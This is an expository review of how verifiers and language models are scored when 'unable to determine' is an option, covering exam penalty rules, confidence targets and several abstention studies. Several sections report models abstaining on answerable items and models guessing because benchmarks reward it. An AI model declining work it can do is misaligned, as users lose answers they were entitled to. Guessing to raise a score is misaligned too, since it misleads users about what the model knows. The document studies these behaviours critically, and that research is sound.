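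Versions A and B have the same score on every measure in the previous table, but the model behaves very differently. In version A, it abstains on 30 answers it would otherwise have accepted, half of them wrongly. It seems to have been saying "right" whenever it didn't know, and the third option has removed those guesses. It now accepts 28.6% of the wrong answers it still judges, down from 50% without the option.

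In version B, the model still accepts half of the wrong answers on which it gives a verdict. But every abstention is on a wrong answer, so the model appears to use "unable to determine" as a mild form of "wrong". If a developer treated its abstentions as rejections, 85 of the 100 verdicts would be correct. In version A, the same policy would give only 70 correct verdicts, no more than the forced test.

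Abstentions can also hide an agreement bias completely. Suppose the model abstains on 20 of the 25 wrong answers it accepted when forced to give a verdict, and its other verdicts stay the same. It now makes five false acceptances and five false rejections, so its errors no longer show the bias. But it doesn't reject any more wrong answers than before, so a system that lets through every answer the verifier doesn't reject will still let through the same 25 wrong answers.

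If the 20 abstentions replace correct rejections instead, the bias towards agreeing becomes more visible. The model accepts 25 wrong answers and rejects only five, so its false acceptance rate on decided items rises from 50% to 83.3%. Coverage is 80% in both cases, but with k = 2 the model scores 50 points when the abstentions replace false acceptances and −10 when they replace correct rejections.

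A report on such a test should therefore include a table of counts with a row each for right and wrong proposed answers and a column for each of the three verdicts. Readers can then calculate coverage, both kinds of accuracy and the penalty score for any k. They also need to know whether a false acceptance rate is a share of all wrong answers or only of those that received a true or false verdict, since in version B the first rate is 20% and the second is 50%. It is also useful to report forced verdicts on the same items, because they show what the abstentions replaced.

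### Right minus wrong in school examinations

Penalty scoring is about as old as the true/false exam. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed 258 sources and found 21 ways to score questions where a student picks one answer. The table lists six rules for true/false or other two-option questions, where R is the number of right answers, W the number wrong and O the number omitted. The last two columns follow from the rules.

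| Rule | First described by | Average points per blind guess | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R − W | McCall, 1920 | 0 | 50% |
| R − 2W | Gates, 1921 | −0.5 | 66.7% |
| R − 3W | Wood, 1923 | −1 | 75% |
| R + 0.7O − W | Staffelbach, 1930 | 0 | 85% |
| R − 1.5W | Cronbach, 1942 | −0.25 | 60% |
| R − 1.8W | Lennox, 1967 | −0.4 | 64.3% |

Right-minus-wrong scoring subtracts the number of wrong replies (W) from the number of right ones (R) to remove lucky guesses, assuming one lucky guess for every wrong reply. If a student answers every item, dividing R − W by the number of items gives the know-or-guess model's estimate of the share of items the student knew.

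For questions with n options, the corresponding penalty is 1 ÷ (n − 1), which also gives blind guessing an average score of zero. Testers call this formula scoring. The Dutch medical progress test uses it, with penalties from 1 point for two options to 0.25 for five, according to *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*. Because the penalty only cancels the gain from a blind guess, a student with any useful knowledge still gains on average by answering.

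Kanzow and colleagues list several objections to R − W. Like the know-or-guess model, it ignores partial knowledge. It treats every wrong reply as a failed guess, even if the student miscopied an answer onto the answer sheet. Scores also depend on how willing a student is to take risks. And if everyone answers every question, the correction doesn't change the ranking. Kanzow and colleagues recommend giving 1 point for a correct reply and nothing for a wrong or missing one, partly because courts in some countries may not accept negative points.

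On true/false tests, giving half a point for each omitted item, with no deductions, resolves the legal objection and always ranks students in the same order as R − W. Under either rule, however, a student trying to maximize their expected score has no reason to omit an item.

### Different penalties for the two kinds of error

In 1942, Cronbach reported that some students favour "true" and also described a scoring rule with unequal penalties. A student lost 62/38 of a point (about 1.63) for marking a true statement false, but only 38/62 (about 0.61) for marking a false statement true. With these penalties, students who choose "true" on 62% of their guesses would average zero points from guessing, both on true statements and on false ones.

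Kanzow and colleagues object that recognising true statements and recognising false ones are equally important in most examinations. The rule can prevent people with a typical leaning towards "true" from gaining or losing by guessing, but it also rewards a stronger leaning. A student who marks everything true on a balanced test would earn about 0.19 points per item.

A verifier may need unequal penalties for a different reason, because a false acceptance can do more harm than a false rejection. Let j be the penalty for a false acceptance and k the penalty for a false rejection. If p is the probability that the proposed answer is right, the earlier calculation gives one threshold for each verdict:

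- accept if p > j ÷ (1 + j)
- reject if p < 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Abstaining is the best choice between the two thresholds, which are separated by a gap only if j × k is greater than 1. With j = 4 and k = 1, the verifier should accept if the probability that the answer is correct is above 80%, reject if it is below 50%, and abstain in between. Cronbach's two penalties multiply to exactly 1, so abstaining is never the best choice under his rule.

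### "Don't know" as a reply

Many medical schools let students answer "don't know" as well as "true" or "false". *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* says the penalties that accompany this option are meant to reduce the random variation that guessing adds to scores and to encourage future doctors to recognise what they don't know. Without a penalty, students answer nearly every question.

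The option can also help separate ignorance from false belief. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* interprets a correct reply as full knowledge, a wrong reply as a misconception and a blank as no knowledge. This is more informative than a plain right/wrong score, but it still counts a lucky guess as knowledge and an unlucky one as a misconception.

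Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, tested the option with 337 Dutch radiology residents. They split 200 true/false items into two tests of 100. Each resident took one test with a "don't know" option and R − W scoring, and another that required an answer to every item and gave a point for each correct answer. The tests were randomly assigned to the two scoring rules, but residents always took the "don't know" version first.

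Scores with the option were more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a test's items rank the same people and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.74 with the option and 0.62 when replies were forced. In nine of the ten groups the researchers compared, the forced version would have needed between 33 and 230 extra items to be equally reliable.

But the scores also depended on how often residents chose "don't know". After adjusting for training length, gender and test version, scores on the forced test explained 27% of the variation in R − W scores. The use of "don't know", including a difference in its effect between men and women, explained another 8%. Among residents with the same forced score and training, each additional percentage point of "don't know" replies was associated with an R − W score 0.39 points lower for men and 0.25 points lower for women. Women used the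 option slightly more often but lost less each time, so the sexes' scores did not differ significantly overall.

The threshold rule predicts this loss. With k = 1, a resident who would be right 70% of the time loses 0.4 points on average by replying "don't know". Residents with more knowledge should lose more, and they did. The 8% may overstate the effect of caution, though, because the forced test was not a very reliable measure of knowledge. Some residents who often chose "don't know" may have known less than their forced scores suggested.

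Ravesloot and colleagues point out that the effect isn't necessarily a flaw if the test is also meant to measure how well doctors judge their own knowledge. The same applies to a verifier whose users want it to withhold doubtful verdicts. But two verifiers with the same knowledge can still score differently because one needs more confidence before giving a verdict, so the tester should tell them the penalty for an error.

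### Stated confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that tests of language models should do this. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. They would also state that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. This reverses the earlier rule by starting from a threshold and calculating the penalty that makes it optimal. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. For a threshold of 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 66.7%.

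"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models guess partly because ordinary tests reward it. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper therefore proposes adding confidence targets, which state how confident a model should be before it answers, to established benchmarks. If researchers only created more separate tests for hallucination, a model that abstains appropriately would still rank lower on the established ones.

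Some standardised exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also announced penalties in advance. Kalai and colleagues see a further advantage in doing this for language models. With a secret penalty, a model that often declines to answer may do best under one penalty and a model that rarely declines under another, but if the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do best under all of them by adjusting how readily it answers. They call this behavioural calibration and don't claim that existing models have it.

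A tester can check whether a model follows a confidence target by giving it the same items with several targets and comparing its accuracy and error rates. On a true/false test, the targets must be above 50%, since any lower target allows the model to answer everything. The check is stronger if the tester also forces verdicts on the items the model declined to decide. On average, the verdicts the model gave should be correct more often than the target, and the ones it withheld should be correct less often. The verifier in the worked case was correct on 78.6% of the items it decided and would have been correct on 50% of the rest. This is consistent with a target of 66.7% or 75%, but with a target of 90% the verifier would be answering too readily.

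Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignore how serious an error is and how uncertain the model was. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a mistake causes in use, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary targets instead, as long as the instructions state them.

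## How models use an "unable to determine" option

Some studies find that models choose an "unable to determine" option far too often, and others find that they hardly use it. Much of the difference seems to come from the items and the prompt.

### Adding "Unknown" to items with definite answers

Ling and colleagues call excessive use of the option "abstention inflation". They tested for it with 1,000 logic puzzles, each of which gave some facts and a conclusion to judge. Half came from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles that take up to 20 steps to solve, and half from FOLIO, whose puzzles people wrote in ordinary language. In both sets, half of the conclusions were true and half were false, so "unable to determine" was never correct.

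Three models judged the items with and without this option, which was "Unknown" for FLD and "Uncertain" for FOLIO. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, excludes items on which the model abstained. All figures are percentages.

| Model and puzzles | Accuracy, two replies | Accuracy, three replies | Abstentions | Accuracy on decided items, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
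| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 92.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 93.6 |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 points, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the items. But errors also fell from about 21% of all items to 6%, so accuracy on the items the models did decide rose from about 79% to 91%.

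Adding "Unknown" to 2,000 four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The models rarely abstained even on one set of logic questions that they often got wrong. They chose the right option only 51% to 73% of the time without "Unknown", but abstained on at most 7.4% of the questions when it was available. The use of letters doesn't explain the contrast with true/false questions, because relabelling the true/false replies as A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points.

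The exact scores may not apply to the public versions of these models. A partner company ran the models on its own computers, and Ling and colleagues warn that this made them perform very differently from the public versions.

### Whether the models could have answered

Ling and colleagues then required a "True" or "False" answer on the items where the models had abstained. The models were right about 66% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence of bias rather than inability. But by their own calculation, 66% accuracy corresponds to a known share of only about 32% under the know-or-guess model. The models would have been guessing on the other two thirds of these items, so abstaining was reasonable there.

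Even 32% may be too high, because the models got a second attempt and learned from the follow-up prompt that the item had a definite answer. The prompt included statements that they could reason the question out and should pay more attention.

The original runs allow an estimate without this help. When the models could answer "unable to determine", the share of items with correct verdicts fell by about 20 percentage points, and the share with wrong verdicts fell by about 15. If the models' other verdicts stayed the same, about 57% of the verdicts they withheld would have been correct, which implies a known share of only 15%. With a penalty of 2 points per error, the option would have raised their scores by about 10 points per 100 items.

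The know-or-guess model also assumes that guesses are split evenly between "True" and "False", which may not hold here. A model that can't find a proof may reply "False" by default. If two thirds of the conclusions it abstained on were false, it would get about 66% of the forced verdicts right by always replying "False", without working out any of the answers. Ling and colleagues don't report how many of these conclusions were false.

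Accuracy on the forced verdicts also varied widely between models and puzzles, from 52.5% to 83.4%. The lowest figure, which is not clearly better than chance, comes from GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where abstentions were most common. The highest implies that the model could have determined the answer in 67% of the cases where it abstained, so bias better explains those abstentions.

When the researchers ran the three-reply prompt three more times, the models abstained every time on 66.1% of the items where they had first abstained. Independent random choices would have produced only 8.2%. This rules out random noise as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the cause is bias or inability, since a model would also keep abstaining on puzzles it can't solve.

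### What "Unknown" means in a logic puzzle

In these puzzles, "Unknown" means that the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that misses a proof and concludes that none exists has made a mistake about the puzzle, but its answer may not reflect any uncertainty. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, 94.6% to 100% of the explanations cited an unanswerable question rather than a difficult one. Ling and colleagues interpret this as models denying an ability they have, but a model that had mistakenly concluded that no proof exists would be expected to give the same explanation.

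One of their examples fits this second explanation. In this puzzle, Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, all employees are wage earners, and all wage earners are human, so Jack must be human. Another premise is that he is either a human or a phone. If this means that he can't be both, he isn't a phone, and the conclusion that he is an iPhone is false.

GPT-5.4-nano answered "Uncertain", reasoning that nothing implied Jack was an iPhone. The researchers count this reasoning as reaching the correct label, "False", but it showed only that the conclusion was unproven. With only "True" and "False" as options, the model correctly answered "False". A two-option test can therefore give credit for incomplete reasoning, and some of the accuracy that the models lost when "Uncertain" was added may have come from such credit.

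A four-option question gives less reason for this mistake, because one of the options is presumably right even if the model can't identify it.

Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option itself causes the abstentions, whatever it is called. When they replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. But they still asked in the instruction whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could easily infer what the odd word stood for. In one reply, a model described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Testing whether an extra option is enough would also require removing "undetermined" from the instruction.

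The models chose the third reply, "Unknown", 85.1% of the time on another 600 puzzles where it was correct, compared with 34.5% on the puzzles with definite answers. In signal detection terms, this is a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a mild bias towards "Unknown".

### Reasoning, internal layers and training

If the models had solved the puzzles before abstaining, their written reasoning should show it. Ling and colleagues used a small language model to identify the conclusion that each piece of reasoning supported. The small model failed to find the correct label in 34.4% of cases without the "unable to determine" option and 37.0% with it, a much smaller change than the drop in accuracy.

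When the models abstained, however, their reasoning supported the correct label in 40.6% of cases and the opposite label in 37.4%. The researchers say they can't distinguish this from an even split. Adding the option can also change the reasoning. On one FLD puzzle, GPT-5.4-nano found a five-step proof when it had two possible replies. With "unable to determine" as a third, it wrote that no fact directly stated what it needed, and stopped looking.

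Evidence from inside a model has similar limits. The researchers translated the activity in each layer of Olmo-3-7B into word probabilities. Offering "UNKNOWN" as an answer made that word much more likely in the last eight of 33 layers. On a logarithmic scale, the effect was 4.7 in the base model, 13.9 after supervised fine-tuning, and only 0.6 in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies.

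Ling and colleagues conclude that the later layers override a correct answer. But the prompt with the third reply includes the word "UNKNOWN" and an explanation of when to use it, which should make the word more likely in any model that follows instructions. The researchers also say that they didn't look for the correct verdict in the middle layers. They inferred that it was there, partly from the forced verdicts.

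Comparisons between versions of Gemma 4 give clearer evidence that training matters. In the two smallest models, instruction tuning made verdicts more accurate but also increased abstention on items with definite answers. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. In the two largest models, instruction tuning still improved accuracy, but the difference in abstention mostly disappeared.

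The researchers suggest that training rewards abstention in the same way whether a question has no answer or is too hard for the model. The models abstained more on puzzles with longer proofs, but the rate could exceed 20% even on puzzles that took one to three steps.

### Evidence of too little abstention

Older models often answered when they should have abstained. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, gave six models questions with a passage to read, then removed the passage or replaced it with an irrelevant one. Without the passage, Flan-T5 switched from answering to abstaining on 91.2% of the answerable questions in a general reading test, but on none of those in two sets of yes/no questions. GPT-4o switched on 62.0% of the questions in one yes/no set and 45.7% in the other.

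The prompt may have caused much of the models' failure to abstain. It instructed them to answer only "Yes" or "No" to yes/no questions, but also to answer "Unanswerable" when they weren't sure. Without the yes/no instruction, Flan-T5 and Llama 2 abstained much more often. In some cases, the models also didn't need to abstain. In a small sample of biomedical questions that GPT-3.5 had answered without the passage, about 90% of its answers were correct.

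When the researchers replaced the passages for these biomedical questions with irrelevant ones, none of the six models ever abstained, and GPT-3.5 shifted strongly towards "no". With no passage at all, GPT-3.5 tended to answer "yes". It sometimes still answered "yes" after the researchers replaced a key word with its opposite, as in "Is Apelin usually decreased in diabetes?" A model that doesn't abstain when it lacks evidence may therefore be biased towards either "yes" or "no".

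Abstaining more often isn't necessarily an improvement. In another set of yes/no questions, some passages supported only the answer "maybe". Most of the models abstained about as often on these questions as on those with a definite answer. GPT-4o had the largest difference, abstaining on 38.2% of the "maybe" questions and 30.1% of the others.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions, including more than 35,000 that had no proper answer. For example, one question is how much medicine to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight, which isn't given. The models replied in their own words, and another model judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

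Depending on the dataset, models abstained on anywhere from nearly all to almost none of the unanswerable questions. When they abstained, they were usually right to. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. These results all come from models that are now old.

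*Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used the same two sources of logic puzzles as the work on abstention inflation, but "Unknown" was correct for half of the items. The ordinary prompt explained all three replies, while a vaguer prompt only listed them. The table shows the percentage of items that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Definite answer, ordinary prompt | "Unknown" correct, ordinary prompt | Definite answer, vaguer prompt | "Unknown" correct, vaguer prompt |
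|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.5 | 27.3 | 12.3 | 69.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.1 | 52.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0 | 66.6 | 19.5 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.5 | 76.0 | 23.2 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 85.8 | 0.3 | 58.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o chose "Unknown" too rarely, while GPT-3.5 and Llama seem to have chosen it too often. When the explanations were left out, GPT-4o also chose it too often. Accuracy on items whose correct answer is "True" or "False" doesn't measure abstention directly, because confusing the two also lowers it. Some of the results also look doubtful, such as the reported rise in GPT-3.5's accuracy on these items from 21.5% to 99.4% when the prompt included solved examples.

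### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of items. Ling and colleagues tested abstention inflation on items where abstaining was always wrong, while Kirichenko and colleagues focused on questions where it was right. A model that recognises most undetermined items but also abstains on a third of the answerable ones can look overcautious in the first test and good in the second.

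Naming the "unable to determine" option in the prompt probably also matters. Wording such as "True, False or Unknown" shows that "Unknown" is acceptable, whereas a model answering freely has to detect without that cue that the question has no answer. This would explain why describing when to abstain in the prompt helped in *AbstentionBench*, and why an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No" had the opposite effect in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

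Tasks also differ in the kind of gap in the evidence. In a logic puzzle, a model that misses one step of a proof can mistake a solvable item for an undetermined one. If a word problem leaves out a number, a model can make the opposite mistake by inventing it, as some reasoning models did in *AbstentionBench*.

The model also matters, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B differed greatly on the same puzzles with the same prompt. No study here varied the kind of item and the naming of the reply separately while keeping the models the same.

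### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

If models decided whether to abstain by weighing the risk of an error, they would abstain more often when errors had worse consequences. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this with 12 versions of four small open models, taken from three stages of training. The questions required short factual answers, not true/false verdicts. The prompt gave a threshold t. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above t.

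Nobody can directly observe the probability that a model uses, so Moon checked two consequences of the rule. If this probability doesn't depend on the stated threshold, a model that follows the rule should never answer more questions when the threshold is raised, and it should never answer a question at a high threshold that it declined at a lower one. A model can pass both checks without following the rule, for example by always abstaining.

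Moon also added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average abstention rate on 500 questions.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a large effect, but raising the threshold did not make the models more cautious. As the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 5.5 points without the line and by 0.8 points with it. Without the line, the models also made inconsistent decisions on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40.1%. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

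With the line, the decisions were mostly consistent, but only because the models declined nearly every question. At a threshold of 50%, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right, so it had declined many questions that it could answer.

The models might fail because they can't estimate their chance of being correct, or because they don't compare that estimate with the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. For example, if that probability is 70%, the model should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%.

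On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They mostly failed to use the threshold even when given the probability. Some also gave considerable weight to their own judgment of the answer, so the test doesn't completely isolate how they compare the probability with the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own chances of being right and the prompt included the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

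A tester can apply the threshold outside the model instead. Moon made each model answer every question, used labelled examples to convert the model's P(True) into an estimated probability that the answer was correct, and kept only the answers above the threshold. This method kept 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. It clearly scored better than the added line at 50%, but the difference at 75% was too small to be sure of. It could score worse than always abstaining when the labelled examples came from a different set of questions.

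Training a model to follow the rule only partly worked. After training with thresholds of 50% and 90%, OLMo 3 answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training with four thresholds corrected this. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions this version answered at a threshold of 75% from 5% to 93%.

These results may not apply to the strongest models. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later tested four leading models, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

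### Abstentions on right and wrong proposed answers

To tell whether the "unable to determine" option reduces agreement bias, a tester needs to know how often models choose it when they would otherwise have accepted a wrong answer. None of the experiments that added the option reports abstentions separately for right and wrong proposed answers. Ling and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false conclusions but combined them in their results, as did *Instruction Boundary*. Wen and colleagues separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but did not split the answerable ones by whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no".

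*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning about patient records, allows "Yes", "No" and two kinds of "Indeterminate". Its over-abstention rate is the share of cases with a definite answer for which the model chooses "Indeterminate". This rate also combines the "Yes" and "No" cases.

*VISTA* (2025) compares human and model labels for 888 claims in a table whose categories include "verified", "contradicted" and "lacking evidence". This format is more informative because it can show whether a model replies "lacking evidence" more often to true claims or to false ones.

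For abstention inflation, the researchers could count how many of the errors that disappeared when "Unknown" was offered were false acceptances and how many were false rejections. They wouldn't need a new experiment, because they know which conclusions are true and have the models' replies with and without that option.
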